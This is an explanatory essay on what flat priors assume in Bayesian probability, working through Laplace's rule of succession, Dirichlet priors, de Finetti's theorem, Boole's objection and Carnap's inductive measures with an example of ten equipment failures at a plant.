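# Flat priors over causes and over whole spectra: what a uniform prior assumes

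## What is a flat prior, and what can it be flat over?

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner holds before considering some piece of evidence. A flat prior, also called a uniform prior, gives equal probability to every item in a chosen space of possibilities, so each of ten possibilities gets 1/10. People use flat priors when they know little about a question and don't want to favour any answer. But a prior is always flat over something, so someone must first decide what counts as a single possibility, and most questions allow several choices.

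Probability here means degree of belief, so giving rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 means being 80% confident that it will rain. Bayesians hold that degrees of belief should obey the ordinary laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states these laws for a finite set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. No possibility has a negative probability, the probabilities add up to one, and the probability of any claim is the total probability of the possibilities in which it is true.

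A degree of belief can concern something that is already settled. Loredo and Wolpert (2024), in *Bayesian inference*, mention that Pierre-Simon Laplace used noisy observations of Saturn's orbit to estimate the ratio of the planet's mass to the Sun's. He gave a probability of 0.99991 that the true ratio lay within 1% of his estimate. Saturn's mass doesn't vary from one measurement to the next, so the probability describes what Laplace was entitled to believe about a fixed quantity. Similarly, the cause of a machine failure last Tuesday is fixed, but an investigator can still be unsure of it.

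### Bayes' rule

When evidence arrives, the prior gives way to a posterior: the probabilities that the reasoner holds after taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule links the two. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D).

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior and P(H | D) is the posterior. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. In practice, one multiplies each prior by its likelihood and then rescales the results.

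Laplace worked through an example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). An urn holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The urn must then hold either one ball of each colour or two white balls. Laplace gave these two hypotheses equal priors of 1/2. A mixed urn yields two white draws with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and an all-white urn yields them with certainty. The products of prior and likelihood are 1/8 and 1/2, which add to 5/8. Dividing each by 5/8 gives posteriors of 1/5 for the mixed urn and 4/5 for the all-white one.

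The two likelihoods, 1/4 and 1, add up to more than one. Loredo and Wolpert point out that a likelihood is a probability of the data, not of the hypothesis, so the likelihoods of rival hypotheses need not sum to one. The prior turns them into probabilities of hypotheses, and a different prior would have given a different answer from the same two draws. Suppose the reasoner had started out thinking the mixed urn twice as probable as the all-white one, 2/3 against 1/3. The products of prior and likelihood are then 1/6 and 1/3, and the posteriors are 1/3 and 2/3. Two white draws multiply the odds in favour of the all-white urn by four whatever the prior.

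Laplace also used the posterior to predict the third draw. He weighted each urn's chance of producing white by that urn's new probability, which gives 1/5 × 1/2 from the mixed urn plus 4/5 × 1 from the all-white urn, or 9/10. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior after two draws is the prior for the third. If the third draw is white, the probability of the all-white urn rises from 4/5 to 8/9.

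Sometimes the evidence rules a hypothesis out altogether. One black draw would be impossible from an all-white urn, so that hypothesis's probability would fall to zero and the mixed urn's would rise to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this sort of updating as two steps, zeroing and then rescaling, and points out that rescaling preserves the ratio between two possibilities that fit the evidence equally well. A reasoner who thought one of them twice as probable as the other still thinks so after updating. The prior alone determines that ratio, however much evidence of that kind the reasoner collects.

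### The principle of indifference

Equal priors usually rest on the principle of indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* states that if exactly one of *n* possibilities must be true, and the evidence favours none of them over the others, each has probability 1/*n*. Someone who knows nothing about the horses in a three-horse race should therefore give each a 1/3 chance of winning.

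Laplace wrote that the theory of chance reduces events to a number of equally possible cases, meaning cases "we may be equally undecided about". In one of his examples, one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. For someone who doesn't know which urn is which, the probability of drawing a black ball from C is 1/3. For someone who learns that A holds white balls, it is 1/2, because that person is still undecided between B and C. For someone who knows that A and B both hold white balls, it is 1. The probability depends on what each person knows, even though the urns are the same.

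Laplace also saw that the equally possible cases must be chosen with care. Take the chance of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. Three of the four possible sequences contain a head, so the answer is 3/4. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert had argued that a head on the first toss makes the second unnecessary, which leaves three cases: heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice. Treating these as equally probable gives 2/3. Laplace rejected this because heads on the first toss has probability 1/2, while each of the other cases has probability 1/4. Knowing how the coin behaves settles this dispute, but similar disputes can't be settled this way when nobody knows the mechanism.

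Mathematicians used the principle of indifference before it had a name. According to *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the term, Jacques Bernoulli applied the idea to balls in an urn in 1713, and Daniel Bernoulli put it more generally in 1738. Laplace also used it but never set it out as a principle in its own right. Johannes von Kries did so in 1886, calling it the "principle of insufficient reason". The economist John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Norton's *Problems for Probability* quotes Keynes's statement of the rule and his immediate warning that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions".

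Bayesians still disagree about how binding the rule is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objective Bayesians say that a reasoner who knows only that a die is symmetrical *ought* to give each face a probability of 1/6, while subjective Bayesians say only that the reasoner *may*. Both camps need to know what the possibilities are before they can apply the rule. The possibilities seem obvious for a die, but they aren't for many other questions.

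### Partitions, densities and parameterisations

A partition divides the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out. "Rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" form a partition. For the roll of a die, "an even number" and "more than three" do not, because both are true of a four and neither is true of a one. The 1/*n* rule makes sense only for a partition, since equal shares of 1/*n* need not be coherent beliefs if the cells overlap or miss something.

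We can partition the same possibilities more or less finely. Loredo and Wolpert use the example of a die and the claim that the number on top is prime. The six faces are one partition, and "prime" and "not prime" are a coarser one. The claim is true for two, three and five, so a prior that is flat over the faces gives it a probability of 3/6, or 1/2. That prior is therefore also flat over "prime" and "not prime", but it is not flat over "six" and "not six", which get 1/6 and 5/6.

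Some unknowns can take any value in a range, so there is no list of values to share the probability among. A bus might arrive at any instant in the next ten minutes. If every instant had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, so each instant gets probability zero and probability is assigned to stretches of time instead. A probability density is the probability per unit of the range, much as the density of matter is mass per unit of volume. A flat density is the same everywhere. For the bus it is 1/10 per minute, so any three-minute stretch within the ten minutes has probability 3/10.

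*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies the same idea to an urn with an unknown fraction of black balls. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a flat prior has density 1 throughout, and the probability that the fraction lies between 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.3. A flat density needs a finite range. Over all the real numbers, the total probability would be infinite for any positive constant density and 0 for a density of zero, so it cannot equal 1.

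A flat prior over a continuous unknown also depends on the parameterisation, which is the choice of quantity that describes the unknown. Physicists, for instance, can describe the colour of a beam of light by its wavelength or its frequency. Norton notes that the wavelength in nanometres times the frequency in terahertz is about 300,000, so light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres has a frequency of 600 terahertz. Either number identifies the colour completely, but a density that is flat over one is not flat over the other.

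### A plant with a series of failures

Suppose a plant has ten failures in a year, each caused by hardware, software or human error. No one has investigated any of them yet or has reason to suspect one cause more than another. What would a flat prior about these failures be?

A cause bin is one category in the list of causes. The three bins must form a partition, so every failure goes into exactly one of them. Some real failures don't clearly fit one bin. For example, a technician may misread a display because the software drew it badly, and somebody must then decide which bin the failure belongs in or add a fourth. For now, we assume that these decisions have been easy and that three bins are enough.

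For a single failure, the evidence favours none of the three causes, so the principle of indifference gives each a probability of 1/3. But a prior has to cover all ten failures together, and it can be flat over at least three different things.

The simplest assumption is that a single common cause is behind all ten failures at the plant. Then the failures are all hardware, all software, or all human error, and a flat prior gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. This prior is flat over the cause bins themselves, with one bin taken as the explanation of the whole series. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* has a two-colour version, in which an urn holds either all black balls or all white ones, with a probability of 1/2 for each.

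Another reasoner might see no reason to assume the failures share a cause, and so consider each one separately. A complete record gives the cause of each failure: hardware for the first, human error for the second, and so on to the tenth. With three options for each of ten failures, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete records, and a flat prior gives each a probability of 1/59,049. Such a record is an example of what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called a state-description. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) defends a uniform distribution of this kind, over every assignment of true and false to the basic statements that is compatible with what the reasoner knows.

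An engineer may care more about each cause's share of the failures than about what caused any particular failure. A spectrum is a full list of these shares, which add up to one, such as 50% hardware, 30% software and 20% human error. Shares can take any value between 0 and 1, so a prior over spectra is a probability density. With three causes, each spectrum is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for all hardware, all software and all human error, with the even three-way split at the centre. A flat prior over spectra gives equal areas of this triangle equal probability. The spectra in which hardware accounts for more than half of the failures fill a smaller triangle in one corner, with a quarter of the whole area, so their total probability is 1/4.

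A spectrum does not determine which failure had which cause, so this prior needs one more step. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* describes the two-way case, in which the reasoner chooses a share uniformly between 0 and 1, then lets each individual case be true with that probability, independently of the others. For the plant, the reasoner supposes that some spectrum holds and that each failure is a separate draw from it. If the spectrum is 50% hardware, each failure has a 1/2 chance of being a hardware failure. For ten failures, this prior gives probability 1/66 to each of the 66 ways of dividing the total among three causes.

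All three flat priors give a probability of 1/3 that hardware caused the first failure. Under the prior over a single common cause, hardware caused the first failure only if it caused all of them, which has probability 1/3. Under the prior over complete records, 19,683 of the 59,049 equally likely records begin with hardware. Under the prior over spectra, the probability is hardware's average share across the triangle. The average shares of the three causes are equal by symmetry and add up to one, so each is 1/3.

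The same holds for software and human error. Three reasoners with these three priors would accept the same bets on the cause of the first failure, but different bets on whether the first two failures share a cause. Assigning "a third for each cause" expresses a belief about one failure and leaves open how the causes of different failures are related.

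## Why can two flat priors express opposite beliefs?

All three reasoners gave hardware a probability of 1/3 of causing the first of the ten failures. Suppose investigators at the plant then trace that failure to hardware. The reasoners now disagree about the probability that hardware also caused the second.

The reasoner who is flat over a single common cause is certain that hardware caused the second failure too, while the reasoner who is flat over complete records still gives this a probability of 1/3, because 6,561 of the 19,683 records that begin with hardware also have hardware in second place.

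The reasoner with a flat prior over spectra gives a probability of 1/2 that the two failures share a cause. Two failures can be divided among three causes in six ways: both hardware, both software, both human error, or one each from two different causes. This prior makes the six ways equally probable, just as it gives 1/66 to each way of dividing ten failures. The two failures share a cause in three of the six ways. The causes are interchangeable, so the answer is the same whichever cause the investigators found first.

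The gap is much wider for all ten failures. Before any investigation, the reasoner who assumes a common cause assigns probability 1 to all ten having the same cause. Three of the 66 ways of dividing the total put all ten failures in one bin, so the reasoner who is flat over spectra assigns 3/66, or 1/22. Only three of the 59,049 complete records have the same cause in all ten entries, so the reasoner who is flat over records assigns 3/59,049, or 1/19,683.

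In the most even division, one cause accounts for four failures and the other two for three each. Any of the three causes could be the one with four, so the reasoner who is flat over spectra gives this division a probability of 3/66 as well. But 12,600 complete records fit it, so someone who is flat over records gives it a probability of 21%. That person considers an even division 4,200 times as probable as a single shared cause. Someone who is flat over a common cause considers an even division impossible.

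### The Dirichlet family

All three priors belong to one family or lie at its edges. A symmetric Dirichlet prior is a prior over spectra. If the K causes have shares q₁, q₂, ..., q_K, its density is proportional to

(q₁ × q₂ × ... × q_K)^(α − 1).

The positive number α is called the concentration. When α = 1, the exponent is zero, so the density is the same for every spectrum. This is the flat prior over spectra. When α is below 1, the density is highest near the edges and corners of the triangle, where at least one share is close to zero. When α is above 1, the density is highest at the even split.

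To see how this prior responds to evidence, suppose investigators have settled n cases and traced n₁ of them to cause 1, n₂ to cause 2, and so on. If we knew the spectrum, each case would be a separate draw from it, and the probability of that particular record would be q₁^n₁ × q₂^n₂ × ... × q_K^n_K. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior, so the posterior density is proportional to

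q₁^(n₁ + α − 1) × q₂^(n₂ + α − 1) × ... × q_K^(n_K + α − 1).

The posterior has the same form as the prior, except that each cause i has its own parameter, n_i + α, instead of α.

The probability that the next case comes from cause i is the average of q_i under this posterior. Write a_i for n_i + α and A for the sum of all the a_i, which is n + Kα. The integral of the expression above over all spectra is Γ(a₁) × ... × Γ(a_K) / Γ(A). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers and satisfies Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x). Multiplying the expression by q_i raises both a_i and A by one, so it multiplies the integral by a_i/A. That ratio is the average we want:

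P(next case is from cause i) = (n_i + α) / (n + Kα).

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) give a more general version in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, in which each cause can have a different starting number. The symmetric version treats the causes alike before any evidence arrives. It amounts to adding α imaginary cases to every bin and then calculating the proportions. When α = 1, each bin gets one imaginary case, which Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek call an "extra count" in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*. With two causes, setting α = 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession.

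The Pólya urn, which Poirier (2010) describes in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, gives a physical picture of the formula. Someone draws a ball from the urn, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball in each of three colours, it holds four balls after one draw, two of them in the colour just drawn, so the chance that the second draw matches the first is 2/4. If it starts with a thousand balls of each colour, the extra ball makes hardly any difference, and the chance of a match is 1,001/3,001.

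### From one cause to unrelated cases

With three causes, the formula gives a probability of (1 + α)/(1 + 3α) that the second failure has the same cause as the first. The three answers from the plant are its limit of 1 as α shrinks towards zero, its value of 1/2 at α = 1, and its limit of 1/3 as α grows without bound.

For all ten failures to share a cause, each of the nine after the first must match those before it. The probability is

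(1 + α)/(1 + 3α) × (2 + α)/(2 + 3α) × ... × (9 + α)/(9 + 3α).

Every factor approaches 1 as α approaches zero, so the product does too. At α = 1 the product is 2/4 × 3/5 × ... × 10/12, which simplifies to (2 × 3)/(11 × 12), or 1/22. As α grows, every factor approaches 1/3 and the product approaches (1/3)⁹, or 1/19,683. The table also includes two values of α that don't correspond to any of the three flat priors.

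| Concentration (α) | Flat over | Second failure has the same cause as the first | All ten failures share one cause | Belief in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | One common cause | 1 | 1 | One cause is behind everything |
| 0.1 | | 0.85 | 0.60 | One cause probably dominates |
| 1 | Spectra | 1/2 | 1/22 | The causes have unknown proportions |
| 10 | | 0.35 | about 1/2,300 | The proportions are probably close to equal |
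| Growing without bound | Complete records | 1/3 | 1/19,683 | The cases are unrelated and each cause has an equal chance |

The average share of each cause is 1/3 in every row, but the rows differ in how far the true share might be from that average. *The Dirichlet Process with Large Concentration Parameter* (Al Labadi and Zarepour, 2011) gives the variance for a more general kind of Dirichlet prior. For the plant, the variance of each share is (1/3 × 2/3)/(1 + 3α). The standard deviation is about 0.24 at α = 1 and 0.03 at α = 100, so when α is high, the reasoner is nearly certain that each cause accounts for about a third of failures in the long run.

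One failure is evidence about the next because the shares are uncertain. If hardware's share could be anything from 0 to 1, a hardware failure is evidence that the share is large, which makes another hardware failure more probable. If the share is known to be 1/3, a hardware failure can't change the estimate, so the probability that the next failure is hardware stays at 1/3.

The picture of imaginary cases can mislead when α is small, because a prior worth almost no imaginary cases can still carry a lot of information. The statistician Jayaram Sethuraman said in an interview, *A Conversation with Jayaram Sethuraman* (2008), that letting the total number of imaginary cases go to zero gives "a very informative prior", because all the probability ends up on a single point chosen at random. At the plant, that point is one of the triangle's three corners, and the reasoner is unsure only about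 which one.

Statisticians have made this mistake in practice. Some use Dirichlet priors to sort data into an unknown number of groups, and because they don't know what value α should have, they put a prior on it too. According to *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2025), several chose a prior that is approximately flat over the logarithm of α. The paper proves that as this approximation becomes closer, the prior probability of a single group approaches 1, and adds that such a prior is likely to overwhelm the data.

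The concentration α can approach zero but can't equal it, because at α = 0 the density has an infinite total and, before any data, the updating formula gives 0/0. A tiny α also differs in practice from certainty that all failures share one cause. Suppose the first failure is hardware and the second is software. Someone certain of a common cause gave this probability zero, so they can't get a posterior from Bayes' rule. Someone with α = 0.001 is very surprised but can still update, giving the third failure a probability of almost 1/2 for hardware, almost 1/2 for software and about 0.0005 for human error.

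### Ten failures and two causes

The conflict between the two less extreme priors is easiest to see with two causes. Suppose another plant has ten failures, each due to either hardware or software. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete records, and 252 of them have five failures of each kind. A flat prior over records therefore gives an even split a probability of 252/1,024, or 24.6%, and ten hardware failures a probability of 1/1,024.

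A reasoner with a flat prior over spectra also has a flat prior over counts. The number of hardware failures can be anything from zero to ten, and each of these eleven totals has probability 1/11, or 9.1%. An even split is therefore no more probable than ten hardware failures. According to Poirier, Thomas Bayes argued for giving every total the same probability. This implies a flat prior over the unknown share.

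Each reasoner looks biased to the other because a prior can't be flat over both counts and records when the totals contain different numbers of records. If order doesn't matter, the probability of a record is the probability of its total divided by the number of orders in which that total can occur (Kirsch, 2018, *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*). Ten hardware failures can occur in only one order, so under the prior that is flat over counts this record has probability 1/11. An even split can occur in 252 orders, so each of those records has probability 1/2,772. A reasoner whose prior is flat over counts therefore considers the all-hardware record 252 times as probable as any particular record with an even split. A reasoner whose prior is flat over records considers an even split 252 times as probable as ten hardware failures.

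Nemenman and colleagues point out that when a prior is flat over whole spectra, the share of any single category is not uniformly distributed, because the shares must add up to one. At the first plant, there are 66 ways to divide the ten failures among three causes. Eleven of them include no hardware failures and only one has ten, so the probability of no hardware failures is 1/6 and that of ten is 1/66. A prior that is flat over the full list of totals therefore favours low totals for each cause taken separately.

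### When order doesn't matter

Under each of these priors, the probability of a record does not depend on the order of the failures. Probabilities with this property are called exchangeable. In Poirier's example with three yes-or-no cases, the sequences 011, 101 and 110 must have the same probability.

This isn't obvious from the updating formula, which takes the cases one at a time. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, works out the probability of a sequence of four cases under the flat prior for two categories. For the plant with two causes, the sequence is hardware, software, hardware, hardware, and the formula gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. If the software failure comes last instead, the formula gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20. Counting gives the same answer. Three hardware failures out of four is one of five equally probable totals, and it can occur in four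 orders, so each order has probability 1/5 × 1/4.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Cases are independent if learning the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Only the prior that is flat over records makes the cases independent. Under the other two, the first failure is evidence about the second, but the evidence would be just as strong if they had happened in the opposite order.

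Exchangeability also makes a prior much easier to specify. With ten cases and two causes, a prior over records takes 1,023 numbers without exchangeability. An exchangeable prior takes only ten, because the probabilities of the eleven totals determine all the others and must add up to one.

Whether exchangeability is reasonable depends on what the reasoner knows. Poirier cites the statistician Mark Schervish's view that judging cases exchangeable means admitting that one can't tell them apart. An engineer who knows that the plant replaced its software in June can tell the later failures from the earlier ones, so they probably shouldn't treat all ten as exchangeable. Zabell makes a similar point about sunrises. Most people think it very improbable that the sun will rise tomorrow but not the day after, and far more improbable that it will fail to rise tomorrow and then rise the day after, so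 they don't regard sunrises as exchangeable.

### De Finetti's theorem

So far we have described some priors as beliefs about shares and others as beliefs about records. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for exchangeable cases, both describe the same belief. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) states his theorem that an endless sequence of yes-or-no cases is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of sequences of independent cases with identical chances. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the result well beyond yes-or-no cases, so it also covers a plant with three causes.

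A mixture here means drawing a spectrum from a prior and then drawing cases independently from that spectrum. The flat prior over spectra is one example, but any prior over spectra is allowed. This process always produces exchangeable cases, because multiplying the same shares in a different order gives the same product. The theorem also establishes the more surprising converse, that every exchangeable belief about an endless series can be reproduced in this way. Poirier emphasises that the existence of a prior over shares is therefore a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. A reasoner with exchangeable beliefs about observable failures is committed to a prior over shares, even if they never mention shares. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) likewise describes putting a prior on an unknown distribution as logically equivalent to assuming that the data are exchangeable.

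Kirsch's proof also shows how to recover the prior over shares. For each number k, one asks how probable it is that the first k cases are all hardware. This probability equals the average value of q^k, where q is hardware's share, and all these averages together determine the prior over q. With two causes, the results are as follows:

- A reasoner who is flat over a common cause gives 1/2 for every k. The matching prior over shares puts probability 1/2 on a share of zero and 1/2 on a share of one.
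- A reasoner who is flat over counts gives 1/(k + 1), which is the average of q^k when every share between 0 and 1 is equally probable.
- A reasoner who is flat over records gives 1/2^k. Only one prior over shares produces these numbers, and it puts all its probability on a share of exactly 1/2.

Giving every record the same probability, for series of every length, is equivalent to being certain that hardware and software will each account for half of the failures in the long run. This is so even though it seems to be the most open-minded choice, since it doesn't favour any course of events over another. At the plant with three causes, the same choice is equivalent to being certain of an even three-way split.

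The theorem needs a series that could continue indefinitely. Wagenmakers and colleagues use an urn containing one red ball and one black ball to show what can go wrong without one. Someone draws both balls without putting the first one back. The two orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but the colours always differ. No prior over shares can reproduce this, because if the share of red is q, two independent draws match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than 1/2.

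A version of the theorem also holds for short series. Zabell explains that any exchangeable belief about ten yes-or-no cases is equivalent to drawing all ten balls, one at a time, from an urn whose mix of two colours is uncertain. If all eleven mixes are equally probable, the results have the same probabilities as ten independent draws from a population in which one colour's share is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. Zabell calls the urn version the Prevost–L'Huilier process, after the two Swiss mathematicians who studied it in 1799. Because the probabilities match, a flat prior over counts is equivalent to a flat prior over spectra for the plant's ten failures.

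The original theorem is nearly right for a series that could continue for a long time but not forever. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote a bound that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980. If ten failures, each with one of three possible causes, are the start of an exchangeable series of 10,000, then some prior over spectra reproduces the reasoner's probability for any event in those ten failures to within 2 × 3 × 10/10,000, or 0.006.

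De Finetti's theorem allows any prior over spectra. The Dirichlet family is convenient, but the Cambridge logician William Ernest Johnson found a better reason to use it in the 1920s. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, Johnson assumed that there are at least three categories, that the cases are exchangeable and that every finite record has a positive probability. He also assumed that the probability of the next case falling in a given category depends only on the number of cases so far and how many of them were in that category. He proved that either the cases are independent or the reasoner must update by the Dirichlet formula. The prior that is flat over records makes the cases independent. A strict belief in one common cause doesn't meet Johnson's conditions, because it gives mixed records probability zero.

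Johnson's last assumption is open to question. Suppose five of ten failures were due to hardware. The assumption implies that the probability of another hardware failure is the same whether the other five were all software or a mixture of software and human error. It also implies that the probability of a human error failure is the same whether the other failures had one cause or two. But an engineer who had seen only hardware failures might reasonably suspect that the plant has only one source of trouble, and a single software failure would end that suspicion. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers allowed predictions to depend also on the number of categories seen so far. Wagenmakers and colleagues report that the resulting priors are mixtures. These priors can put some of the probability on the corners of the triangle, where one cause is behind every failure, some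 on the edges, where only two causes operate, and the rest on the interior.

Someone who accepts all of Johnson's assumptions still has to choose α. In 1924 Johnson had assumed that every way of dividing the total was equally probable, which gives α = 1. Zabell notes that Johnson came to see this assumption as hard to justify and replaced it with the more general one, which allows any positive α.

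## Which flat prior lets a reasoner learn from experience?

A thousand hardware failures in a row are very strong evidence that the next failure will be hardware under a flat prior over spectra, but no evidence under a flat prior over complete records. This difference bears on the problem of induction, which is the problem of what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past.

David Hume gave a classic statement of that problem in 1748. Zabell suggests that Thomas Bayes may have had an answer within a year, because one of Bayes's notebooks has entries dated 1746 and 1749 and, between them, a proof of a rule from his famous essay. But the essay had little immediate influence, and the method became widely known mainly through Laplace.

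### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace supposed that every case has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally probable. This is the flat prior over spectra for two categories. After r successes in m cases, the probability that the next case is a success is

(r + 1)/(m + 2).

The rule has a short derivation when every case so far has been a success. The prior makes all totals of successes equally probable, and m cases have m + 1 possible totals, so the probability of m successes in a row is 1/(m + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of m + 1 successes in a row is 1/(m + 2). The probability of one more success after m successes is the second probability divided by the first, which is (m + 1)/(m + 2).

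Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell thinks this may be the most ridiculed statement Laplace ever made, and that most of the ridicule is unfair. The figure uses only the evidence from repeated sunrises, and Laplace added at once that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

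Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay after Bayes died, had already used the same example. He imagined a person newly arrived in the world who sees the sun set and doesn't know whether it will ever come back. Price calculated the odds that the sun's chance of returning is more than 1/2. They are 3 to 1 after one return and roughly double with each further return.

Some philosophers objected to giving probabilities to an unknown chance. Prevost and L'Huilier's urn gives the same rule without assuming such a chance. Every mix of two colours in the urn is equally probable, and balls are drawn without replacement. If the first m balls are all black, the next is black with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2), however many balls the urn holds. Several people rediscovered this, including a Scottish bishop, Charles Terrot, in 1853 and the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1918. Drawing without replacement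 is often more realistic, as when a naturalist tags each raven after noting its colour and so never counts the same bird twice.

Prevost and L'Huilier doubted that such calculations explain why people expect the sun to rise. They wrote that a child or an animal expects it too, without calculating anything. They attributed the expectation mainly to the association of ideas.

### Boole's objection

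The rule depends on treating all proportions as equally probable. George Boole, in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), called this an "arbitrary method of procedure" and showed that an equally natural choice gives a very different answer.

Boole represented each sunrise as drawing a white ball from a bag of black and white balls. He made all "constitutions" of the bag equally probable, where a constitution gives the colour of every ball. A bag of μ balls has 2^μ constitutions, so each has probability 1/2^μ. This is a flat prior over complete records, with balls in place of failures. Under this prior, each ball has a 1/2 chance of being white whatever the colours of the others.

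If the bag holds infinitely many balls, there is no chance of drawing the same one twice. The probability of m white draws is then 1/2^m, and of m + 1 white draws, 1/2^(m+1). The probability that the next ball is white after m white draws is the ratio of the second to the first, which is 1/2 for every m. Even after a million white balls, the next is as likely to be black as white. Boole concluded that "past experience does not in this case affect future expectation" and confirmed the result with a second, longer calculation.

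The bag has to be infinite because Boole put each ball back after drawing it, and in a finite bag the next draw might be a ball that has already come out. After one white draw from a bag of μ balls, the probability of another is 1/2 + 1/(2μ), which is 3/4 for two balls and 0.505 for a hundred. But the reasoner has still learned nothing about the other balls.

Boole used this prior as an example to show that an answer depends on the hypothesis used to fill a gap in the data. He was not recommending it, and he believed that probability theory could not tell people which hypothesis to choose. He made the same objection to an argument by Augustus De Morgan about the planets, whose orbits lie close to a single plane. De Morgan calculated that such close alignment would have a probability of 0.00000012 if all inclinations were equally probable, and he inferred odds of more than eight million to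 one that some cause was responsible. Boole pointed out that the answer also depends on the prior probability that there was no such cause and on the probability of the alignment if there was one, neither of which was known. De Morgan's odds follow only if these probabilities are 1/2 and 1 respectively.

### Carnap's two measures

Almost a century later, Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice when he tried to build a logic of induction. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he distinguished state-descriptions, which are complete records, from structure-descriptions, which give only the number of individuals of each kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates them with four individuals that may or may not have a property B, which gives 16 state-descriptions that fall under five structure-descriptions.

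Carnap's measure m† gives every state-description the same probability. His measure m* gives every structure-description the same probability, then divides that probability equally among its state-descriptions.

| Individuals with B | Number of state-descriptions | Probability of each under m† | Probability of each under m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
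| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

If the first three individuals have B, only two state-descriptions fit the evidence, one in which the fourth also has B and one in which it doesn't. Under m† the two are equally probable, so the fourth individual has B with probability 1/2. Under m* their prior probabilities are 1/5 and 1/20, so that probability is 4/5, in agreement with Laplace's rule.

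Carnap rejected m† for this reason. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, quote his remark that m† amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Carnap thought this contradicted the basic principle of all inductive reasoning.

Carnap could not reject m† on more formal grounds, because it obeys the laws of probability, rules out no state-description in advance and treats all individuals alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these requirements guarantee only that seeing one individual with B never lowers the probability that the next has B. Carnap needed a further assumption to guarantee that it raises that probability.

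That assumption favors uniform worlds. Under m*, the record in which all four individuals have B is six times as probable as any particular record in which exactly two do. Earlier philosophers had tried to justify induction by claiming that nature is uniform. Carnap regarded m* as a replacement for this claim because m* is a rule for assigning probabilities, not a claim about nature. But someone who adopts m* still assigns a higher probability to uniform worlds than someone who adopts m†.

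Carnap never said that m* was the only acceptable measure. In 1952 he published a whole "continuum of inductive methods", indexed by a number λ. If n_i of the n cases so far belong to category i, and there are K categories, the probability that the next case belongs to i is

(n_i + λ/K)/(n + λ).

This is the Dirichlet formula with λ = Kα, which Johnson had reached before him. It is a weighted average of the observed share, n_i/n, with weight n/(n + λ), and the initial probability, 1/K, with weight λ/(n + λ). The weights are equal when the number of observed cases equals λ, so a large λ means slow learning. With two categories, λ = 2 gives m*. After three successes in three cases, the probability of a fourth is 0.80 if λ = 2, 0.57 if λ = 20 and 0.51 if λ = 200. As λ grows without bound, the method approaches m†.

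In 1952 Carnap treated the choice of λ as a practical matter. He wrote that a person may change an inductive method "just as he changes a saw or an automobile", when it no longer satisfies him and a better one is available. He later preferred to base the choice on general principles.

### The probability of a law

A flat prior over proportions makes the next case easy to predict but gives very little support to laws that cover every case.

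Take a population of a million ravens, of which a naturalist has examined 5,000 and found them all black. By Laplace's rule, the next one is black with probability 5,001/5,002, or 99.98%. But the probability that all million are black is only 5,001/1,000,001, or about 0.5%. In general, after m confirming cases in a population of n, a universal law has probability

(m + 1)/(n + 1).

The formula comes from the same ratio as before, since the prior probability of n black ravens in a row is 1/(n + 1) and that of m in a row is 1/(m + 1). The naturalist would have to examine about half of all ravens before the law became more probable than not. If the population is infinite, the law's probability stays at zero no matter how many ravens the naturalist examines.

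Some defenders of Laplace accepted this. De Morgan calculated that if 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. He admitted that this is "at variance with all our notions", and explained that people's confidence in laws also draws on other knowledge, such as long experience of regularities in nature. Carnap's defence was instead to measure the support for a law by the probability that it will hold in the next case, which can be high even when the law's own probability is zero.

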